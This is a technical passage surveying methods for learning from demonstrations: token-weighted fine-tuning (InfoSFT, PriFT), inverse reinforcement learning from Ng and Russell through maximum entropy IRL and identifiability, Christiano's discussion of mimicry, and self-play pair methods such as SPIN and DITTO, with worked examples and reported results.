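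The developer does not know $p$, so InfoSFT replaces it with a constant, $\bar p = 0.93$, which is close to the average confidence of several models in their own correct answers. The weight of each token is then

$$w(q) = q \left[\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values become zero. Without this step, training would make common words such as "is" and "of" less likely whenever the model was already sure of them.

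| Probability the model gives the token | SFT weight | DFT weight | InfoSFT weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The weight is greatest for tokens to which the model assigns a probability of about 0.57. The theory only partly supports this choice, because the proof that a constant can replace the expert's true probability assumes that $q$ is at most $\bar p/e^2$, or about 0.13, and so does not cover these tokens.

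The experimental support is better. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained three models on mathematics solutions and measured the accuracy of each model's most likely answer.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B, MATH | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen-Math-1.5B, AMC | 34.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen-Math-7B, MATH | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-Math-7B, AMC | 39.8 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
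| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 0.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 13.2 |

The AMC test has only 83 problems, but InfoSFT was best in all six comparisons. In coding it did about as well as DFT. In training on chemistry questions and on tool use, it also struck a better balance between learning a new task and keeping old abilities.

Plain SFT worked better than InfoSFT when the demonstrations were far from anything the model would write. After two passes over long reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1, SFT reached 52.4% on AMC and InfoSFT 47.5%, both up from 43.7%. InfoSFT had given almost no weight to the unfamiliar tokens that mark the start of a reasoning trace, so the model never adopted the format. One pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best AIME result, 20.8% against 20.0% for two passes of SFT, but the difference is tiny for a test of 30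 problems.

In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) object to computing token weights from the model being trained. Under DFT, tokens that the model already favours get larger weights, which makes the model favour them more. Their method instead takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the starting model. With this change alone, the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model solved within 16 tries rose by 14.8 percentage points. InfoSFT also computes its weights from the model being trained, but it partly avoids the problem because it ignores tokens whose probability exceeds 0.93.

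Another of their experiments casts doubt on the idea that unlikely tokens are mostly noise. They trained a model on medical questions, using the frozen copy to select tokens. Weighting tokens by their probability gave an accuracy of 35.8%, against 33.4% for SFT. Training on only the less likely half of the tokens gave 35.7%, while training on only the likelier half gave 30.6%, worse than not training at all. The less likely tokens may contain most of what there is to learn in an unfamiliar subject.

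A demonstrated token can have low probability because it is odd or because the model has not yet learned it, and the probability alone doesn't show which. Xie and colleagues show that giving a token a weight $w$ below one is the same as training towards a mixture, with a share $w$ of the demonstrated token and a share $1-w$ of the model's current predictions. The second part produces no learning, so reweighting can reduce how strongly the model copies a doubtful token but cannot indicate a better one. To add that information, Xie and colleagues replace the second part with a blend of the model's own predictions and those of a teacher model, which the demonstrations do not provide.

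## Inferring a reward from good behaviour by maximizing the margin

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that explains an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to maximize it, whereas supervised fine-tuning copies the behaviour directly. Suppose a driver keeps to the right lane but leaves it to avoid a slow lorry. A copying method has two different actions to imitate, but a single reward that favours the right lane and heavily penalizes collisions explains both. That reward also still applies in traffic the driver never encountered.

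Most of the theory comes from robotics, where researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$. In IRL, the developer knows all of these except the reward.

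### Why demonstrations never settle the reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Write $a_1$ for the action that the expert takes in each state. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition, which must hold for every other action $a$:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

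Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, the total discounted reward the expert collects from that state onward. So the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, satisfies the condition because every state then has the same value and no action is better than any other. Any behaviour is optimal under such a reward, so no demonstration can rule it out.

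Suppose a robot can go to the kitchen or the hall at each step, and it sees an expert who always goes to the kitchen. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{kitchen}} \ge R_{\text{hall}}$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 5 and 4.9, or 0 and 0. More demonstrations don't help choose between them, because always going to the kitchen is optimal under all three.

Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the expert's action beats the next best action by the widest margin, summed over the states. The rewards need an upper limit, since multiplying them all by ten would otherwise widen the margin tenfold. Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty for large rewards, which favours solutions in which only a few states carry a reward. The result is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

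If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives the kitchen 1 and the hall −1, the greatest contrast available. The expert's behaviour doesn't show that the hall is that bad. With a strong enough penalty on large rewards, the best solution is again zero everywhere. Maximizing the margin is a convention for picking one reward, and the developer's settings determine the size of the contrast.

### Matching the expert's features

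Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a developer can use the margin to match an expert without finding the expert's reward. They note that competent drivers can't write down how much a safe distance is worth compared with speed or a preferred lane. They assume the developer can at least list the features that matter, such as being in the right lane or having just hit a car. Each feature $\phi_i(s)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

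The expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, which measure how much of each feature it accumulates in an average run, with later steps counting for less. The developer estimates the expert's, $\mu_E$, by averaging over the demonstrations. If a policy comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, then

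$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

This holds for every permitted $w$, including the true one, so the developer does not need to know which $w$ is true. For this reason, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as a way around the ambiguity of rewards.

The procedure for finding such a policy has four steps.

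1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$\max_{t,\,w}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\mu_E \ge w\cdot\mu^{(j)} + t \;\text{ for every policy } j \text{ found so far}, \quad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

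The limit on the length of $w$ makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one. It is also the problem solved by a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with the line or plane that leaves the widest gap between them. Here the expert's feature expectations are the only point in one group, and those of the policies found so far make up the other. Nobody has to collect the bad examples, because each is the best policy for an earlier guess at the reward.

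When the procedure stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert, to within $\varepsilon$, under the true reward. A person can inspect the candidates and pick one, and with $k$ features, inspecting $k+1$ of the candidates is enough. The developer can also skip the inspection and mix the policies, choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The feature expectations of a mixture are the weighted average of its members'. The margin in step 2 equals the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture, so a small margin guarantees that some mixture nearly matches the expert.

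### A worked example

Suppose there are two features. The initial policy stays put and has feature expectations (0, 0). Two other policies are available, A with (1.0, 0.2) and B with (0.1, 1.0), and the expert has (0.55, 0.6).

| Round | Policies found so far | Weights | Margin | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | (0.676, 0.737) | 0.814 | A |
| 2 | Initial, A | (−0.196, 0.981) | 0.480 | B |
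| 3 | Initial, A, B | none needed | 0 | stop |

In round 1, the widest margin comes from weights that point straight from the initial policy to the expert. Under these weights A scores 0.823, the expert 0.814 and B 0.805, so reinforcement learning returns A. In round 2, the weights must score the expert above both the initial policy and A. The best choice gives both a score of zero and the expert 0.480. B scores 0.961, twice the expert's score, and is added to the list.

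The expert lies halfway between A and B, so in round 3 no weights can put the expert ahead of both. The margin is zero and the procedure stops. The resulting policy tosses a fair coin at the start of each run to choose between A and B. Its feature expectations are (0.55, 0.6), the same as the expert's, so its expected reward equals the expert's whatever the true weights are.

The reward given by the last weights, however, penalizes the first feature, although the expert accumulates plenty of it, and under that reward the expert does half as well as B. An even mixture of A and B can be optimal under a nonzero reward only if A and B score the same, which requires positive weights in the proportion 8 to 9. The weights in round 1 were within one degree of that direction, but round 2 moved them 53 degrees away from it. In round 3, weights in that proportion achieve the largest possible margin,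 which is zero, but so does a reward of zero everywhere.

Abbeel and Ng also describe a simpler version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps only one point, its best approximation to the expert so far, and moves that point along the line towards each new policy. In this example, the remaining distance after three rounds would be 0.170 instead of zero. In their experiments, the simpler version converged slightly faster than the quadratic-program version.

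### How many rounds and demonstrations it takes

For $k$ features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the margin falls to $\varepsilon$ after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. As long as the distance to the expert exceeds $\varepsilon$, each new policy multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k}/\sqrt{k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$, which is slightly less than one. The proof assumes that some mixture of the available policies can match the demonstrations, or come very close.

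A second theorem covers the demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy earns at most $\varepsilon$ less than the expert if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The proof bounds the chance that the average of any one feature is far off, and adds up these chances over the $k$ features. For 64 features, 95% confidence, and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible total reward, the theorem requires about 100,000 demonstrations, and the proof of the previous theorem limits the number of rounds to about 56,000. These are worst-case figures, and the experiments needed far fewer demonstrations and rounds.

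In one set of experiments, Abbeel and Ng had an agent move around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, gave a few of them positive rewards, and used one feature per region. Their method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the three alternatives needed far more demonstrations. One alternative copied the expert's action in cells the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, and never matched the expert because good behaviour varies within a region.

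This comparison favours IRL in some ways. The features described the true reward exactly, and the method could compute the best policy for any reward because it was given a model of the grid. The copying method was also little more than a lookup table. A modern neural network generalizes to situations it has not seen, so the experiment does not show that IRL needs fewer demonstrations than supervised fine-tuning would today. But it illustrates how much a good list of features can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The method needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had rewards, though not how large the rewards were.

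One of them also drove in a highway simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. For each style, the table shows the share of time spent in collisions and the weight the method gave to collisions.

| Style | Expert | Learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
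| Right lane, swerve off the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The policies reproduced all five styles, and most of the weights make sense. But in the last style the driver never left the middle lane, and so gave no evidence about which of the other lanes was worse. The learned reward still penalizes the right lane (−0.510) almost twice as heavily as the left (−0.277). Abbeel and Ng also chose each policy by inspecting the candidates from 30 rounds, so the results depend on their judgement as well as on the demonstrations.

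### A margin that grows with the difference

Abbeel and Ng's procedure requires the same margin over every alternative. For the student's letter to a professor, a slightly stiff letter and a rude one would both have to score below the polite one by the same amount. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) make the required margin larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. They wanted robots to plan routes across open country, where an engineer can easily draw a good route but struggles to say how heavily to penalize each type of terrain.

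Let $f(y)$ be the total features of a route $y$, let $y_E$ be the expert's route, and let $L(y)$ be a loss, such as the number of cells on $y$ that the expert's route avoids. The method solves

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\zeta \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot f(y_E) + \zeta \;\ge\; w\cdot f(y) + L(y) \;\text{ for every route } y.$$

A route that differs from the expert's in one cell must score at least 1 less, and a route that differs in ten cells must score at least 10 less. There may be no weights that satisfy every constraint, so the slack variable $\zeta$ permits a shortfall, with a penalty of $C$ per unit. Abbeel and Ng fixed the length of the weights and maximized the margin, whereas Ratliff and colleagues fix the margins and look for the shortest weights. The absolute size of a margin means little in either case, because it can be rescaled together with the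 weights. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to the alignment of language models, makes this point about a constant margin.

The method can't check every route separately, but it only has to check the strongest competitor, the route with the highest $w\cdot f(y) + L(y)$. An ordinary route planner can find it if each cell the expert avoided carries a bonus. If the competitor outscores the expert's route with this bonus included, the method raises the weights of features that the expert's route has more of, lowers the weights of features that the competitor has more of, and plans again.

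Suppose the expert's route crosses ten cells of road and a shortcut crosses six cells of grass. With all weights at zero, both routes score 0, and the bonus raises the shortcut's score to 6. Ignoring the small effect of the $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ term, an update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight of grass to −0.6. It would also raise the weight of road to 1, but Ratliff and colleagues cap the weights at zero, since a robot that earned a reward for driving could gain by circling forever. The shortcut now scores −3.6, or 2.4 with the bonus, which is still above the expert's 0. A second update lowers the weight of grass to −1.2 and the shortcut's score to −7.2, which is more than 6 below the expert's, so the constraint holds.

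The ranking of the alternatives comes from the loss the developer chooses, not from the demonstration. Counting cells works well for routes, because a route through neighbouring cells is usually almost as good. It would work badly for letters, because counting the words that differ would put a polite paraphrase far from the demonstration and a copy with one added insult very close to it.

Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on a satellite image with a single example route. In a part of the map it had not seen, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and stayed under the trees if the example had done so. On data from a laser scanner, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the expert's next step. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor, probably because its errors compounded. They also had a person label regions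 as having a low or high penalty for crossing, and learned a penalty map from those labels. The map looked right, but its routes were significantly worse than those learned from example routes.

Unlike Abbeel and Ng's mixture of policies, the learned weights carry over to new maps and destinations. Ratliff and colleagues only need a reward whose best route resembles the expert's, and they do not claim that the expert had these weights in mind.

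### A probability model in place of the margin

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to both methods. Margin methods have difficulty when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens because people make mistakes and the features leave things out. Matching the expert's features is ambiguous because many mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no way to choose among them. Bagnell co-wrote both this paper and *Maximum Margin Planning*.

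Their solution is to choose, from all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, the one with the highest entropy. This is the most evenly spread of them, so it adds no preference beyond what the features require. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a path $\zeta$ with features $f_\zeta$ is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\,w\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

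Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model makes every path equally likely.

To find the weights, the method maximizes the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient for a demonstrated path is

$$\nabla_w \log P(\zeta_E) = f_{\zeta_E} - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta,$$

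which is the difference between the expert's features and those the model currently expects. Training raises the weight of anything the expert does more often than the model. It ends when the averages match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies here too.

In the worked example, we can treat staying put, A and B as three paths. If the expert takes A in 45% of runs, takes B in 45%, and stays put in 10%, then A and B are each 4.5 times as likely as staying put, so each must have a reward of $\log 4.5 \approx 1.50$ relative to it. The weights that achieve this are (1.23, 1.38), in the proportion 8 to 9. The method finds the direction that the margin procedure missed, and also a scale, which it gets from how often the expert lapses by staying put. If the expert never stayed put, the probability of doing so would have to be zero and the weights would grow without limit.

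Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 trips held out of training.

| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct |
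|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probability model for each turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The turn-by-turn model gives a turn a higher probability when the best route after it is better. This can distort the probabilities of whole routes. If one turn leads to a single route and another leads to two, and all three routes are equally good, the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each a third.

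The maximum entropy method's advantage over the margin method is statistically significant but modest, at 3.5 percentage points of distance. The test also suits a probability model, because real drivers vary and the task is to predict what they do. A developer who wants a robot to take good routes rather than typical ones may care less about this difference. But according to Ziebart and colleagues, the maximum entropy method also scales better to many features, because the number of demonstrations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of features, while margin methods rely on techniques that scale linearly.

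### What it would take to identify the reward

A probability model may seem to remove the ambiguity, since it uses how often the expert does each thing as well as what the expert does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that a large part of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Suppose that the expert maximizes total discounted reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, which leads to choices that vary in a predictable way. The developer knows the resulting policy $\pi$ exactly. Then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

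$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, and $v$ is the value of each state under it.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

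The freedom is in whether the reward treats an action as good in itself or good for what follows. Take a person who goes to the gym 73% of the time and rests otherwise, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. If being fit has no later value, going to the gym must be worth 1 more than resting. If being fit is worth 2 more than being unfit, going must be 0.8 less pleasant than resting, since $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here, but they predict different behaviour if a pill could make people fit.

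To tell them apart, the developer could observe somebody who has the same tastes but cares less about the future. This person would go to the gym just as often if the first explanation is right, and less often if the second is. Cao and colleagues prove that two such sets of observations, with different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to an added constant. They also point out that maximum entropy IRL tacitly assumes that $v$ is the same in every state, which means treating the expert as short-sighted.

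For a chatbot, the consequences depend on what counts as an action. If a whole answer is a single action and nothing follows it, the last term disappears and the reward is $\beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ plus a constant for each prompt. Comparisons leave the same constant undetermined. If each token is an action, the developer can move reward from one token to another without changing the policy, so the developer cannot tell from demonstrations which words earned the reward. Both results assume that the expert's choices follow the model exactly and that the developer has seen enough demonstrations to know every probability.

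### A quirk that the learner cannot copy

The guarantee for feature matching assumes that the learner can do what the expert does. In a post republished as Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano examined what happens when it can't. He describes Abbeel and Ng's reward as a classifier that distinguishes the human from the machine. Suppose that an AI learns a video game from a human who plays for points but sometimes also collects a star, which the AI cannot learn to do. The classifier may then learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained on this rule will try to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

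An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the features are points and stars, and the expert is at (0.8, 0.5). The AI can play for points, which gives (0.8, 0), or chase stars clumsily, which gives (0.1, 0.2). The algorithm starts from a policy at (0, 0). Its first weights are positive for both features, so the best policy is to play for points. This already matches the expert's points, so the widest margin in the next round comes from weights of (0, 1), which reward only stars. The best policy for this reward is to chase stars clumsily, which earns an eighth as many points as the expert.

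Abbeel and Ng's full procedure fails less badly, because it keeps the earlier policies. The mixture closest to the expert chases stars in 19% of runs and averages 0.67 points. The margin gets stuck at 0.481, so the stopping rule never applies. But the result depends on the units. If the developer measured stars on a scale three times as large, the closest policy would chase stars in every run and average 0.1 points. A person who inspected the candidates would pick the one that plays for points, but only if they knew that points are what matters.

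The same post makes the broader criticism that the method can never outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk that a linear classifier can measure. This is true of the mixture that matches the expert, but not always of the individual policies on the list. In the worked example, if only the first feature had any real value, policy A would earn 1.0 and the expert 0.55, though someone would still have to recognize that A was better.

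Christiano accepts the limitation deliberately. Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* distinguishes a liberal approach, which infers the expert's goals and pursues them, from a conservative one, which tries to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large class. The liberal approach could discover that stars are incidental, but it could also infer the wrong goal and pursue it in ways no expert would. Christiano prefers the conservative approach, which forces the AI to stay close to the expert, because he does not trust the inference to judge behaviour very different from the expert's.

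The proposed fix is for the expert to change the demonstration. The expert inspects the classifier, or plays the game to see what makes it output "human", and then tries to score as many points as possible while being classified as the AI. With a linear classifier, reading the weights may be enough. When human players find that collecting stars gets them classified as human, they stop collecting stars, and the developer retrains the classifier. In the numerical example, the new demonstration is at (0.8, 0), which the AI can match exactly.

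Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* develops this into a game. The human must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like the AI, while training pushes the AI to look like the human. If the classifier can recognize success, it can distinguish an AI that fails at the task from the human. The AI can therefore learn any task that both can complete in ways the classifier cannot tell apart. There may be fewer such tasks than either could complete alone. For example, if the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, both can move, but they have no way of moving in common. Christiano suggests that AI assistants could help the human act in ways the AI can copy.

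When the person and the AI share no way of doing the task, the result depends on how the AI approximates a demonstration it can't match. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls it sensible to fall back on maximizing a reward or a rater's score, but he would like to avoid some of the problems of maximization. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* considers a cleaning robot that sees a person jump onto a table to reach the top shelf. If the robot recognizes that it can't jump, it can revert to a safe default, which avoids a bad imitation but leaves the shelf dirty.

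Christiano's fix also needs a classifier that people can understand. Like DAgger, it needs an expert who is available throughout training, so it does not work with demonstrations that already exist.

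## Using the model's own outputs as the missing bad examples

Abbeel and Ng's procedure had to run reinforcement learning to get each bad example. Bad examples are easier to get with a language model, because the model can answer every prompt in the data.

### How a demonstration becomes a pair

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. With $\beta = 1$, the log-probability of a demonstration under that policy is $r_\phi(x,y) - \log Z_\phi(x)$ plus a fixed term for the reference model, where $\phi$ stands for the reward's parameters and $Z_\phi$ is the optimal policy's normalizing constant. To improve the reward, we need the gradient with respect to $\phi$. The fixed term drops out, and $\log Z_\phi(x)$ gives

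$$\nabla \log Z_\phi(x) = \sum_{y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y')}}{Z_\phi(x)}\, \nabla r_\phi(x,y') = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

The fraction is the optimal policy itself, so the sum over all possible answers becomes an average over the policy's own answers. The full gradient is

$$\nabla \log \pi^*_\phi(y \mid x) = \nabla r_\phi(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*_\phi}\big[\nabla r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

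Each update raises the reward of a demonstration and lowers the reward of the current policy's outputs. When the reward is linear, this gives Ziebart and colleagues' gradient, which is the expert's features minus the average features under the model. One sampled output is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average over the policy's outputs, so each demonstration and sample form an artificial pair.

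Suppose the expert writes the student a polite letter 90% of the time and a curt one otherwise, while the reference model writes a polite one 20% of the time. If both rewards start at zero, the gradient for the polite letter is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, and for the curt one, $-0.7$. Both gradients reach zero when the policy writes polite letters 90% of the time. Some pairs still have a polite sample as the loser, but the increases and decreases in the polite letter's reward now cancel.

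For a fixed set of pairs, the difference between the two rewards has no upper limit, so training could widen it forever. Zeng and colleagues use the logistic loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}},\; y'\sim\pi}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, except that nobody has compared the two answers. It gives a pair less weight the more the demonstration's reward already exceeds the other answer's.

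The algorithm starts from a model that has been through SFT and then repeats three steps.

1. The current policy answers the prompts, and the developer pairs its answers with the demonstrations.
2. The developer trains the reward model on these pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the new reward, with a penalty for leaving the reference model.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that, for a reward fixed in advance, the objective measured on $n$ demonstrations approaches its true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But training chooses the reward to fit those same demonstrations, so this result doesn't rule out overfitting.

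In the first experiment, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters wrote 10,000 summaries of Reddit posts, which served as demonstrations for a 1-billion-parameter model. After SFT, GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time. The new method raised this to 33%. The reward model also became better at predicting which summaries people had preferred in a separate set of comparisons. However, the large model had already been trained with RLHF on human comparisons. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can pick up preferences from another model's examples, but it doesn't show that developers can do without comparisons altogether.

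### SPIN: pairing demonstrations with the previous checkpoint

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had already used such pairs without a separate reward model. They describe SPIN as a game between two versions of one model. The older version, $\pi_t$, answers the prompts, and the newer one learns a score $f(x,y)$ that is high for demonstrations and low for these answers. If the next policy maximizes that score with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ for leaving $\pi_t$, it is proportional to $\pi_t\, e^{f/\lambda}$. SPIN then uses the same shortcut as DPO and lets the policy supply the score, $f = \lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. The loss is

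$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big], \qquad d = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)},$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the older version's answer. This is the DPO loss with the previous checkpoint as the reference model. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference model and writes the next set of answers. The 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues points out that SPIN is related to the reward-learning algorithm above as DPO is to RLHF.

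Chen and colleagues prove that training cannot lower the loss any further once the policy matches the expert. In that case $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so $d$ averages zero whatever the new policy is. Because the logistic loss is convex, its average is at least its value at the average $d$, which is $\log 2$. Leaving the policy unchanged makes $d$ zero for every pair and gives a loss of exactly $\log 2$, so no other policy can do better.

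They also work out where each round would end if training reached the exact minimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

In the two-letter example, each round moves the policy $1/\lambda of the remaining distance to the expert, measured in log-odds. With $\lambda = 2$, the probability of a polite letter rises from 0.20 to 0.60, then 0.79, then 0.85. With $\lambda = 1$, it reaches 0.90 in one round. If $\lambda$ is below 1, each round overshoots the expert, and if it is below one half, each round ends farther from the expert than it began. Small values can still work in real training, which stops well short of the minimum. However, Chen and colleagues note that a larger $\lambda$ makes training more stable as the policy approaches the expert.

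Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on UltraChat, a large set of dialogues, and reused 50,000 of the same prompts. Four rounds of SPIN raised the model's average on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and later rounds less. Further SFT on UltraChat added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model also scored higher on the leaderboard than a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4. An OpenAI model produced the UltraChat dialogues, although Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data.

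In one example of what a negative can contribute, a user asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration warns that current data are not available, then names buses. The starting model's answer, used as the negative, gave exact but probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. After one round of training, the model gave a warning like the demonstration's and described the options without figures.

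Others have since adapted SPIN to image generators, as SPIN-Diffusion. SPIN's results were weaker in a later test on text. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues compared it with their own method, starting from a similar Mistral model and again using UltraChat. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, with scores out of 10. RewardBench measures how often a reward ranks the better of two answers higher, so guessing would give about 50%. For SPIN, the reward is the one the policy implies.

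| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.9% | 62.2% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.8% | 61.7% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| Separate reward model, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Separate reward model, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.8% | 48.9% |

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, SPIN's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 39.9% for the starting model to 24.8% after the second round. Chen and colleagues saw no such drop. They kept the previous round's synthetic answers in the training data from the second round on, which may have helped. Zeng and colleagues searched only minimally for good settings, so their results are better evidence that SPIN can be fragile than that it usually fails.

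The separate reward model became much better at ranking chat answers and reasoning, but its accuracy on safety fell to chance. Most ordinary dialogues give no reason to refuse, so comparing them with the model's answers may teach little about when a refusal is better.

### DITTO: learning from a handful of examples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial pairs to teach a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten demonstrations. The method, DITTO, begins with a short round of SFT. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the demonstrations to these answers. Seven emails with ten samples each give 70 pairs, and the model can write new samples during training.

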